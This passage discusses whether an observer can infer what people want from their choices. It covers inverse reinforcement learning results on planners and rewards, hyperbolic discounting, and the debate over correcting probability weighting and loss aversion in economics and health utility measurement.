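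p(R) = π

The observer knows a person's policy π and wants to work out her planner p and her reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. Their one-line proof uses the planner that produces the policy whatever the rewards are. So if the observer knows nothing about the person's planner, her behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

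The three explanations of the cheese sandwich are three pairs of a planner and a reward function.

| | Reward for cheese | Reward for ham | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants cheese and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Take whatever has the higher reward |
| She wants to avoid cheese and chooses perversely | −1 | 0 | Take whatever has the lower reward |
| She wants neither | 0 | 0 | Take cheese, whatever the rewards |

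The first row looks sensible when there is only one choice to explain, but Armstrong and Mindermann call all three pairs *degenerate* because they can fit a lifetime of behaviour in the same way. In the first, the woman always wants to do exactly what she does. If she sleeps through her alarm, she wanted to sleep through it. In the second, she always does what she least wants. In the third, she wants nothing and acts only from habit.

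A fourth pair reverses both parts of the most sensible account of what she wants and how she goes wrong. In this version, she hates everything we thought she liked, and her planner pursues what she hates, with the same lapses as before. This pair fits her behaviour exactly as well as the sensible account does.

An observer who acts on the wrong account can do a lot of harm. Suppose he has to choose one of two sandwiches for her, and on a scale from −1 to 1 she may value either one at 1 and the other at −1. The wrong choice would mean a loss of 2. If he tosses a coin, the expected loss is 1, and he can't guarantee a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that this holds generally. Whatever the observer does, there is some reward function on which the loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

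### The simplest explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest account of someone's choices doesn't separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes. Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the facts, and the same preference might seem to exclude an account on which someone secretly hates everything she pursues, since that account seems needlessly complicated.

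They measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for the woman's policy is a million characters long. We can turn it into the third degenerate pair by adding a short instruction, say 50 characters, that she wants nothing and her planner just follows this policy. We can also recover her policy from any other pair that fits her behaviour, including the sensible one, by adding an instruction of, say, 50 characters to run the planner on the rewards. The program for the sensible pair must therefore be at least 999,950 characters long, or we could use it to write a shorter program for her policy. So it can be at most 100 characters shorter than the program for the degenerate pair, out of about a million. The same reasoning applies to the other two degenerate pairs.

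Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is much longer, because it has to contain much that her policy doesn't. Their example is anchoring, in which people who have just thought about the last digits of their social security number let those digits affect what they will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would have to include how much stronger it is and why the effect counts as a mistake. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, so an account that suits one observer contains details that another would change.

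They offer this as a conjecture, not a proof. But even if it were false, simplicity would not single out the sensible account. Reversing that account takes only a few extra characters, so the account in which the woman hates what she pursues is always about as simple as the one in which she likes it.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much either. Counting how long a program takes to run doesn't rule out the program that represents her as having no desires, since it takes hardly any longer than her policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow us to say that she acts from habit in half of all situations and wants exactly what she does in the other half.

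The theorem assumes that the planner can be any function from rewards to policies, however unlike a human mind. It also assumes that the observer knows what the woman would do in every situation, including ones she will never meet, so he can't learn anything by watching her for longer. But he knows nothing of what happens inside her head. Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann require a reasonable programming language, meaning one that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign. Otherwise, someone could invent a language in which the sensible account was a single character and every other account was enormously long.

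The observer can make progress if we drop the first assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann think he might infer the rest from enough data if he starts with some modest assumptions about how people plan and what they tend to want. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and that these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that they didn't get only from watching behaviour.

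Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions *normative* and compare the problem to Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. For an interpreter, the comparison is misleading. A woman's wants are facts about her, whether or not she ought to have them, and so is the way they lead to her choices. An interpreter can assume that she overweights small chances without recommending that she do so. The theorem shows that he can't derive this assumption from her choices alone, but not that he has to derive it from a theory of how she ought to choose.

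### Knowing the kind of mistake

Even if psychologists have told the observer what kind of mistake a person makes, he may not be able to work out what she wants. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study people who give less weight to rewards the longer they have to wait for them. If each day's delay reduces the weight by the same fraction, the discounting is *exponential*, and a person's plans stay consistent as time passes. Experiments suggest that people are closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, in which a reward after t periods gets a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply the weight falls. The first period of delay then matters more than later ones, as it did for the woman who wouldn't wait a day for an extra $10.

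In Skalse and Abate's example, a woman is thinking of joining a gym. Joining has a reward of −1 and exercising a reward of −16, but being fit afterwards has a reward of 30. Going home at any point is worth 0. With k equal to 1, joining and exercising looks worthwhile from the front desk:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once she has joined, exercising is no longer in the future, and going home looks better:

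−16 + 30/2 = −1

Her next step depends on how she handles this conflict. If she is *resolute*, she sticks to her first plan, joins and exercises. If she is *naïve*, she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind, so she joins and then goes home without exercising. If she is *sophisticated*, she foresees the change and never joins. The observer therefore needs to know more than the shape of her discounting. If he sees a woman walk past the gym every day, he can't tell whether she has no interest in fitness or badly wants to be fit but expects that she wouldn't exercise if she joined.

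Even if he knows that she is naïve, he can't be sure what she wants. A second naïve woman might like joining things, slightly dislike exercise and not care about being fit.

| | Joining | Exercising | Being fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Second woman | 1 | −1 | 0 |

At the front desk, the second woman also values joining 1 more than going home, because she plans to join and then leave. Inside, she also values exercising 1 less than going home. The two women will therefore behave in the same way. Skalse and Abate allow for people who sometimes pick the worse option, and who do so more often when the difference is small. That doesn't help here, because the differences are the same for both women, so they will make the same mistakes equally often. But a friend should advise them differently, because if we count later rewards in full, the first woman would gain 13 by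 joining and exercising, while the second does best to join and go home.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment they consider. Whatever a person wants, some other set of wants would have led to exactly the same behaviour, yet the two sets would lead to different behaviour in someone who discounted the next period differently. So an observer can't work out what she would do if she were more patient, however long he watches her in that environment. The theorems cover only environments in which every series of choices comes to an end. They also leave prospect theory to later work, so their results don't show how much probability weighting would hide.

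### Watching someone in several environments

If the woman discounts exponentially and plans well, her choices still fit more than one account of what she wants, but the same actions are best under all of them as long as nothing else changes. Suppose she counts later rewards in full, joins the gym and exercises every day. She may dislike exercise (−16) and value being fit (30), or she may enjoy exercise (14) and not care about being fit. Either way, she gains 13 from her membership.

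Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey what economists and computer scientists have learned about such cases. *Dynamic discrete choice* is the economists' name for the study of people whose choices affect the options they will have later. In both fields, researchers know that we can build a rival account by giving each situation a number h, and setting

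new reward = old reward + β × (average h of the next situation) − h of this situation

where β is the weight that the person gives to the next period. In the gym, β is 1. If h is 30 when she is fit and 0 otherwise, exercising goes from −16 to 14, because it leads to being fit, and being fit goes from 30 to 0. We have moved the reward from the end to the means, and her behaviour stays the same.

To tell the two women apart, the observer has to change what their actions lead to. If each woman has an injury and knows that exercise can no longer make her fit, the first will give up the gym and the second will keep going. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that if we observe someone in two environments that differ enough in this way, we can work out her rewards up to a constant. The constant doesn't matter because the zero on such a scale is arbitrary.

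Sometimes the observer doesn't need to know which account is right. If the gym raises its fee by 5, both women will stay, and if it raises the fee by 15, both will leave. Rawat and Rust mention work showing that economists can reliably make some predictions of this kind even when they can't identify a person's rewards. But an account that fits perfectly now may predict badly when circumstances change. For example, an observer can fit someone's behaviour by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often she takes it. Like the account on which she always wants exactly what she does, this fits because it just redescribes her behaviour, so the observer can't use it to predict what she would do after an injury.

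All this assumes that the person is trying to maximise her rewards, apart from some random variation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that if we don't know how she plans, observing her in more environments isn't enough to tell what she wants. The two claims are compatible because the second doesn't assume that she is trying to maximise her rewards. For example, a woman who hates exercise and always does what she hates will behave just like a woman who loves exercise and always does what she loves, even after an injury changes what they do.

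The observer must also know how the woman weighs the future and what she thinks her actions will lead to. Economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. Even if the observer knows both, choices in a single environment contain too little information. If there are ten situations with two actions in each, her behaviour gives us ten independent numbers, one for how often she takes the first action in each situation, but there are twenty rewards to estimate. Economists often fill the gap by assuming the reward for one action in every situation, for example that going home is always worth 0. If that is wrong, their estimates will be wrong too, even though they fit the data perfectly.

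### Evidence other than choices

The easiest way to find out why the woman took the cheese sandwich is to ask her. Asking can also distinguish people whose choices look the same. The first gym member will probably say that she wishes she had exercised, and the second will wonder why anyone would. Karl can tell us what he hopes will happen to his wood, which no choice he could make would show us.

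But speech is behaviour too, so a planner that can make a woman take what she doesn't want can also make her say what she doesn't think. Her answer rules out perversity and habit only if we assume that she is trying to tell the truth and knows her own mind. Armstrong and Mindermann give some reasons to doubt the second assumption. People describe their values differently when an interviewer changes the order of the questions. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's choices, the respondents disagreed about which were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

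We could also give the woman new information. Suppose she always takes the sandwich on the left, and we tell her that today the cheese is on the right. She will still take the ham if she only has a habit of reaching left, but she will reach right if she wants cheese. A perverse woman who wants ham will also reach right, as will one who takes cheese from habit without wanting it. New information can therefore show that a choice depends on a person's beliefs, or that a belief was false, as when someone stops buying lottery tickets once she learns the odds, but it can't show whether she wants what she tries to get.

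To separate the two, it helps to find a task in which we already know either the person's goal or her beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. We can reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game, so the researchers could infer what she believed about her chances from where she aimed her serves. If we know what someone believes, we can infer what she wants instead. In an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and believe, based on the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. If she ever plays a hand in which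 she knows what he is holding, we can tell from her choice which of them she wants to win.

However, this works only because we think she plays to get what she wants. A tennis player who wanted to lose but mistakenly chose serves that helped her win would look just like a champion. Nobody believes in such a player, but we can't rule her out from the serves alone.

If we could look inside Alice's head and see whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner, we might not need to watch her play another hand. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest this, but add that we would first have to know which process in her brain was about the cards and which was about Bob. Lewis's answer was to identify a brain state by what it usually does in other people. If a state usually leads people to reach for cheese when they see it, it counts as a desire for cheese, even in someone who takes ham because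 of it. An interpreter can then discover that someone is choosing perversely, because her brain state usually leads other people to choose the opposite.

Facts about other people can also exclude some of the strange readings of Karl. If belief and desire are separate states, we can ask what each does in people who share only one of them with him. On the second reading in the table, Karl was sure that the wood wouldn't flourish and valued the other outcomes at 7. Leaving the money is worth 6 instead of 7 if we combine these desires with his beliefs on the first reading, and 4.5 if we combine these beliefs with his desires on the first. So people who shared only his beliefs or only his desires might choose differently, and we could use their choices to work out which reading was right.

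But Elliott shows that this wouldn't exclude the third reading, on which Karl expects a small wood and wants one. That reading swaps the small wood and the flourishing wood in both his beliefs and his desires. If we make the same swap for everyone else, the comparison between people doesn't change. An interpreter who rejects this reading has to assume that people who pay for trees generally want them to grow.

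## Should an observer correct for mistakes before inferring preferences?

A woman who treats a 1 per cent chance as if it were 5.5 per cent might pay $5.50 for a 1 per cent chance of $100. An observer who knows how she weights chances could correct for this before inferring her preferences, and would then conclude that she wants money in the ordinary way. But the correction assumes that her weighting is a mistake, and she may not agree.

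### Do people stand by their choices?

Leonard Savage is the best-known person to have changed his mind. At a conference in Paris in May 1952, Allais asked him over lunch to make two choices. In Savage's account, the first was between a sure $500,000 and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second was between an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000. Savage chose the sure $500,000 in the first and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second, which broke an axiom of his own theory.

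He later imagined a lottery with 100 tickets. In each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option he takes, so he ignored them. For the other eleven tickets, he had to decide in both choices whether to give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He found that he wouldn't, so he switched to the $500,000 option in the second choice. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his original preferences.

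Savage had to change at least one of his choices to satisfy the axiom, but the axiom did not determine which. He decided by consulting his preference about the eleven tickets, which Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, treat as just as automatic a reaction as the preference it replaced. They accept that Savage reasoned his way to consistency and that other people could do the same, but they deny that his example helps economists who claim to find and counteract other people's errors. An observer who had seen only Savage's first answers could not have known which of them he would keep.

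Savage was also defending a theory, so he had an unusual reason to want his choices to fit it. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave choices like Allais's to 29 people. Those who had violated the axiom read an argument for it, those who had obeyed it read an argument for violating it, and everyone chose again. Violating the axiom was still the most common response. However, the group was small and the money was imaginary.

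A later test with 147 people, who chose for real money, had much the same result. At first, 60 of them violated the axiom. After reading the argument for it, 32 of the 60 changed their choices to obey it. But 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it changed theirs after reading the argument against it, so the number of violators went from 60 to 61. The kind of violation did change. At first, people were about as likely to take the risky option and then the safer one as to take the safer one and then the risky one, as Allais expected. By the end, 50 of the 61 violators were following Allais's pattern. Nobody had given them an argument for the other pattern, and it is hard to think of one.

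*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts this kind of test with one in which people consider an axiom in the abstract and only later find out that their own choices break it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran a test of the second kind with 110 people, mostly students. They showed each axiom as a rule, using coloured circles to stand for unknown gambles. For example, a person who adopted the rule for transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C, while a person who didn't adopt it would choose between A and C herself. Any of these decisions might determine what she was paid.

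In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, about 85 per cent of people adopted a typical axiom. About 10 per cent adopted its opposite, such as a rule that gives C to someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposites to catch people who would agree to anything. Everyone then chose between gambles, and people who had adopted an axiom broke it as often as people who hadn't. Anyone whose choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted saw the two side by side and could change the choices, give up the rule or leave both as they were. The experimenters repeated the test of the independence axiom online with 500 people.

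| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(In the remaining cases, people did both or made changes that still broke the rule.)

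These results support Savage fairly well on transitivity. Most people who discovered a cycle in their preferences removed it, and hardly any decided that they didn't mind cycles. The support for independence is much weaker. In the laboratory, people left nearly half of the conflicts unresolved, perhaps because they were tired or didn't follow the explanation. Online, people who had adopted the opposite of independence were just as ready to change their choices to fit that rule as people who had adopted independence were to fit theirs. Some of those who changed their choices to fit independence may have been following whatever rule they were shown.

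The online group also took a test of whether they stop to check the first answer that comes to mind. Among those with below-average scores, 36 per cent changed their choices to fit independence and 17 per cent gave up the rule. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either (27 and 30 per cent). If people changed their choices because they had understood why the axiom is compelling, we might have expected the better reasoners to change theirs more often.

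### The same pattern without any risk

Another way to test whether probability weighting is a mistake is to look for it where there are no probabilities. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), the economist Ryan Oprea asked people to put a price on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 10 boxes contained $25 and the other 90 were empty. Under one rule, a person who took the set would get the contents of one box opened at random, which gave her a 10 per cent chance of $25. Under the other, she would get the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $2.50 for certain. Oprea called the second a *mirror* of the gamble.

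A person who pays $4 for the gamble might like long odds, but paying $4 for the mirror can only be a mistake, because it is worth exactly $2.50. Yet the 184 people in the main experiment overpaid for mirrors with a few full boxes and underpaid for mirrors with many, much as they did for the gambles. When the boxes contained losses, they made the opposite errors. Overall, the pattern was 97 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles. People who showed it more strongly in one also tended to show it more strongly in the other (correlation 0.62). Fifty-nine per cent showed it at least as strongly in the mirrors as in the gambles, while 14 per cent showed it only in the gambles.

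Oprea concluded that people misprice gambles largely because combining many amounts into one is hard, and that we can learn little from this mispricing about what they want. If so, advisers and governments should not treat it as a preference to be respected.

Oprea's critics think the experiment mostly measured confusion. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in a comment also called *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, found that 75 per cent of the participants made at least one error on questions about how the boxes worked. The others mostly valued mirrors correctly and valued gambles as prospect theory predicts. Uri Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21 per cent of Oprea's participants put a higher price on 10 boxes of $25 than on 90 such boxes, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier experiments on gambles. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* reports that when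 people priced mirrors by this method, 55 per cent made that error.

Careless answers can look just like probability weighting. Suppose that nine people in ten value every mirror correctly and the tenth picks a price at random between $0 and $25, so that his prices average $12.50. The average price for each mirror will then be

10 full boxes: 0.9 × $2.50 + 0.1 × $12.50 = $3.50

90 full boxes: 0.9 × $22.50 + 0.1 × $12.50 = $21.50

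The group appears to overweight small amounts and underweight large ones, even though nine out of ten people made no mistake. The median prices are still $2.50 and $22.50, which is why the critics prefer medians.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replies that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that errors fell sharply as people worked through them. Even among people who made no errors, the average price of every mirror he used to test for the pattern differed from its true value in the direction prospect theory predicts. When people missed the true value, they did so in that direction about three quarters of the time. He also says that his conclusion about gambles depends on the correlation between the prices of mirrors and gambles, and never required those prices to be the same. That correlation is about as strong among people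 who made no errors.

Carelessness could explain both the direction of the errors and the correlation. Someone who picks a random price for 10 boxes of $25 will overpay nine times out of ten, because nine tenths of the scale lies above $2.50. Someone who isn't paying attention to the mirrors probably isn't paying attention to the gambles either, so the correlation could arise because careless people show the pattern in both and careful people show it in neither.

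Simonsohn and Oprea agree that such errors can look like probability weighting and that earlier experimenters paid too little attention to them. They disagree about how much of the earlier evidence the errors explain. The errors can't explain all of it, because 72 per cent of people took the gamble in Kahneman and Tversky's choice between a sure 5 pounds and a long shot, and random choices would have pulled that figure towards 50. But the 1992 weights came from prices, which careless answers distort, so some of the probability weighting that an observer wants to correct for may be noise.

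In his *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denies that he wanted to replace prospect theory, and says that economists have long been unsure what it describes. His experiment would at least help an observer find out what it describes in a particular person. The observer could ask the woman with the lottery ticket what she would pay to receive the average value of 100 boxes, where one contains $100 and the rest are empty. If she offers $5.50, though the average is $1, her price for the ticket is no evidence that she likes long odds. If she offers $1 for the boxes and still pays $5.50 for the ticket, she cares about something the boxes don't give her, such as the chance of winning.

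She may also not know what the ticket is worth to her. In *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, Enke and Graeber use the term *cognitive uncertainty* for a person's doubt about which decision is best for her, given what she wants. They admit to having this doubt about how much of their own money to put into shares. If the woman would be equally happy with any price between $1 and $8, an observer who reports her true price as $1 is being more exact about her preferences than she is.

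### Correcting a patient's answer

Health economists have to decide about correction in practice, because they ask patients to choose between gambles in order to measure how bad an illness is. In a *standard gamble*, which works like the holiday lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, an interviewer asks a woman what chance of a cure would make her indifferent between living with constant back pain and having an operation that would either cure her or kill her. Let full health have a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. If she says 90 per cent, and she maximises expected utility, then living with the pain has a utility of

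0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90

In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed using prospect theory to interpret such answers and expected utility theory to give advice. They assumed that the patient takes life with the pain as her starting point, so that a cure is a gain and death is a loss. People tend to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, which economists call *loss aversion*. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that losses count about 2.25 times as much. Their weighting functions give a 90 per cent chance of a gain a weight of 0.71 and a 10 per cent chance of a loss a weight of 0.17. If u is the utility of living with the pain, a cure would gain her 1 − u and death would lose her u. She is indifferent when

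0.71 × (1 − u) = 2.25 × 0.17 × u

so u is about 0.65. Correcting only for the weights would have given 0.81, and correcting only for loss aversion would have given 0.80.

If each year counts equally, ten years with the pain are worth nine healthy years before the correction and six and a half after it. The benefit of curing her for those ten years therefore rises from one healthy year to three and a half, which could move her treatment a long way up a health service's list of priorities.

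The correction also changes the advice she gets. Suppose a surgeon offers her an operation with an 80 per cent chance of a cure and a 20 per cent chance of death. An adviser who uses expected utility theory will tell her to refuse if her utility for life with the pain is 0.90, but to accept if it is 0.65. Yet she has already said she wouldn't have the operation unless the chance of a cure was at least 90 per cent.

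Bleichrodt and his colleagues had good reason to distrust the uncorrected figure, because it usually disagrees with the utility economists get by asking for certainty equivalents. The two methods would agree if people maximised expected utility, but probability weighting and loss aversion affect the two kinds of answer differently. In an experiment, the correction removed the disagreement. This suggests that the corrected figures measure something real, although both methods could agree and still be wrong.

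The correction also assumes that this patient is like the average participant in experiments about money. If losses count only 1.5 times as much as gains for her, the utility of living with the pain is 0.74. An operation with a 70 per cent chance of a cure would then be a bad choice for her, although it looks like a good one if the utility is 0.65. Bleichrodt and his colleagues recommended their correction for cases where nobody can go through the answers with the patient and let her resolve any conflicts herself.

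Her answer is only a probability. To convert it into a utility, an economist needs some theory of how she makes choices. If he finds correcting her answer too speculative and simply records a utility of 0.90, he has already assumed that she maximises expected utility, and the evidence for that is worse than the evidence for prospect theory.

### Throwing out choices instead of correcting them

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel wanted to judge what is good for people without attributing hidden utilities to them. In their approach, set out most fully in 2009, one option is better for a person than another if, when both are available, she sometimes chooses the first and never the second. If she chooses each in different circumstances, the economist doesn't say which is better. But before comparing her choices, he may discard any she made under suspect conditions.

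Bernheim and Rangel give the example of an American visitor to London who looks left and steps into the road in front of a car coming from the right. She didn't notice the car, so her step is no evidence that she would rather be hit than wait on the pavement. They would discard a choice if there is evidence, for example from neuroscience, that the person's attention, memory, or ability to predict or learn failed.

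This rule suits the gambler who has the odds wrong. If the woman buys a ticket because she thinks it has a 5.5 per cent chance of winning, we can ignore the purchase and look at what she does when she knows the chance is 1 per cent. The rule does little about probability weighting by someone who knows the odds. In that case she noticed everything relevant and understood what she might win, so there is no obvious reason to discard her choice, but Bleichrodt and his colleagues would still correct it. The two approaches disagree because they define mistakes differently. Bernheim and Rangel look for something that went wrong in how she saw her options, while Bleichrodt and his colleagues start from an axiom that she violated.

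Dietrich and colleagues argue that knowing someone's choices violate a requirement of rationality is never enough to recover her true preferences. If she chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, an economist also has to know which choice was the mistake, and he can find that out only from how she came to make them. Bernheim and Rangel do ask which choices were mistakes, but if they find nothing wrong with any of the three, they can't recommend any of the options over the others.

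### The inner rational agent

In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected to the whole practice of correcting people's choices to infer their preferences, which they called *preference purification*. They argued that economists who do this picture a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. In this picture, the inner agent has consistent preferences, the shell distorts them when the person chooses, and correction recovers them. Infante and his colleagues said that psychologists have found no such agent, and that economists have not explained what mental process would give it consistent preferences.

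Infante and his colleagues illustrated the problem with a café customer called Joe, who chooses whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. Many economists would say that Joe truly prefers one of them and that the display interferes with his choice. To test this, Infante's team imagined someone with all of Joe's feelings but with perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. He might still feel more like cake when he sees it first. If he knows that the display caused the feeling, he makes no reasoning error by acting on it, because no one can work out by reasoning alone whether to want cake. Removing Joe's limitations therefore need not leave him with one true preference.

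This is a strong objection to some corrections but not to all of them. If Joe picks up a slice of cake thinking it is quiche, we can say he made a mistake without positing an inner agent, because he will say so himself once he tastes it. The objection is stronger against correcting the patient's utility from 0.90 to 0.65. She may never have had a view that matches 0.65, and it is unclear what would be going on in her mind if that was how she really felt and 0.90 was a distortion. Prospect theory contains a term called utility, but this doesn't show that she would use that utility, with undistorted probabilities, if she were free of error.

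The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to them the same year. In his view, economists can correct preferences without believing that people have an inner rational agent. They need only ask what a person would prefer without particular mistakes, and use the answer as evidence of what would be good for her. Hausman had long argued that satisfying a preference doesn't in itself make someone better off. A person's preferences are evidence of her welfare when she is well informed and thinking about her own good, as most of us are when we choose a pair of shoes. Someone who corrects for a false belief therefore improves the evidence, as a doctor does by repeating a blood test on a patient who forgot to fast.

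Hausman's answer works best when we know what would count as removing the mistake. We can tell the patient the real odds, or describe the operation first as 80 per cent survival and then as 20 per cent death. It is harder to say what she would prefer without loss aversion, because nobody can remove it and ask her again. An economist who uses a formula to correct for it is predicting an answer that he can't check with her. He may still have good reason to think that the pain is worse for her than her first answer suggests, but that supports a belief about her welfare and doesn't show that she already prefers the operation.

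### Preferences without an inner agent

Glenn Harrison and Don Ross, an economist and a philosopher, have defended ascribing preferences to people without claiming to find them inside anyone's head. They rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means treating something as having beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do whatever makes sense given them. We take this stance towards a chess computer when we say that it wants to protect its queen. Dennett thought that something has those beliefs and desires if such predictions reliably succeed and we would miss a real pattern in its behaviour without them. On his view, each belief or desire need not be stored in a separate part of it.

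Harrison and Ross add statistics to this idea. An economist asks a person to make many choices between gambles and estimates which theory of risk best describes them. Because the theory describes the whole pattern of her choices, the economist can call another choice a mistake if it doesn't fit. Harrison and Jia Min Ng applied this method to insurance in 2016. They estimated people's attitudes to risk from their choices between lotteries, then used each person's own attitudes to judge whether her insurance decisions had left her better or worse off.

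They did not require those attitudes to agree with expected utility theory. Suppose the lotteries show that the woman in the phone shop weights chances as Tversky and Kahneman's students did, even when she knows the odds. In that case, full cover was worth about $165 to her, so her $90 policy was a good buy. At $200, it would have been a bad buy even by her own standard.

This avoids the inner rational agent, and it lets an adviser criticise a choice without criticising the person's attitude to risk. But it depends on which choices the economist uses to describe her. If she pays $200 for the policy, he can say that buying it was a mistake because it doesn't match her choices between lotteries. He could also say that the lotteries, which are unfamiliar and for small sums, failed to show how much she dislikes losing a phone. Dennett's own account doesn't settle this, because he accepted that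 two descriptions might fit someone's behaviour about equally well, and that there might then be no further fact about which was right.

Harrison and Ross could reply that an economist should favor evidence from choices the person clearly understood, and should check his description of the person's preferences against choices he didn't use to produce it. Both precautions are sensible, and the dispute over Oprea's boxes shows why the first is necessary.

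### Whose preferences, and whose advice?

Infante and his colleagues asked whether corrected preferences belong to the person. Hausman mostly asked whether these preferences are a good guide to what would benefit her. Someone can answer one question without answering the other.

Savage's revised preference was his own, because he arrived at it himself and stood by it. A friend who later reminded him of it would be holding him to his own view. But even if 0.65 is the best estimate of how bad the pain is for the patient, she has not accepted the argument that leads from that estimate to the operation. A health service deciding how much to spend on back surgery may still use the estimate, because it can't interview everyone, has to put some number on the pain, and isn't telling any particular patient to risk her life.

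Even when a preference is a person's own, that also doesn't determine what her friends should advise. If the woman in the phone shop has thought about it and still wants to give long odds extra weight, that preference is hers. Her friend may still tell her that the ticket is a waste of money, just as he might tell a smoker who has thought about it to give up. He would be wrong only if he claimed that she had wanted to avoid buying the ticket all along.

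An adviser can correct his reading of someone's utilities without having to follow expected utility theory when he recommends a choice. Suppose the patient follows Buchak's theory and gives a chance p of the better outcome a weight of p². Her answer of 90 per cent then means that life with the pain has a utility of 0.90², or 0.81. An interpreter who assumed that she maximised expected utility would have put it at 0.90 and would need to correct that figure. The operation with an 80 per cent chance of a cure has an expected utility of 0.80, just below 0.81. If the chance were 85 per cent, expected utility theory would recommend the operation, because 0.85 is more than 0.81. But by her own standard the operation would be worth only 0.85², or about 0.72, and she should still refuse.

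A doctor therefore needs an argument that her caution is unreasonable before he tells her to have that operation, and he can't get one by measuring her utilities. He can put the argument to her and see whether she changes her answer. If she doesn't, he has still learned that the pain is worse for her than he thought, which is a reason to look for a safer treatment.
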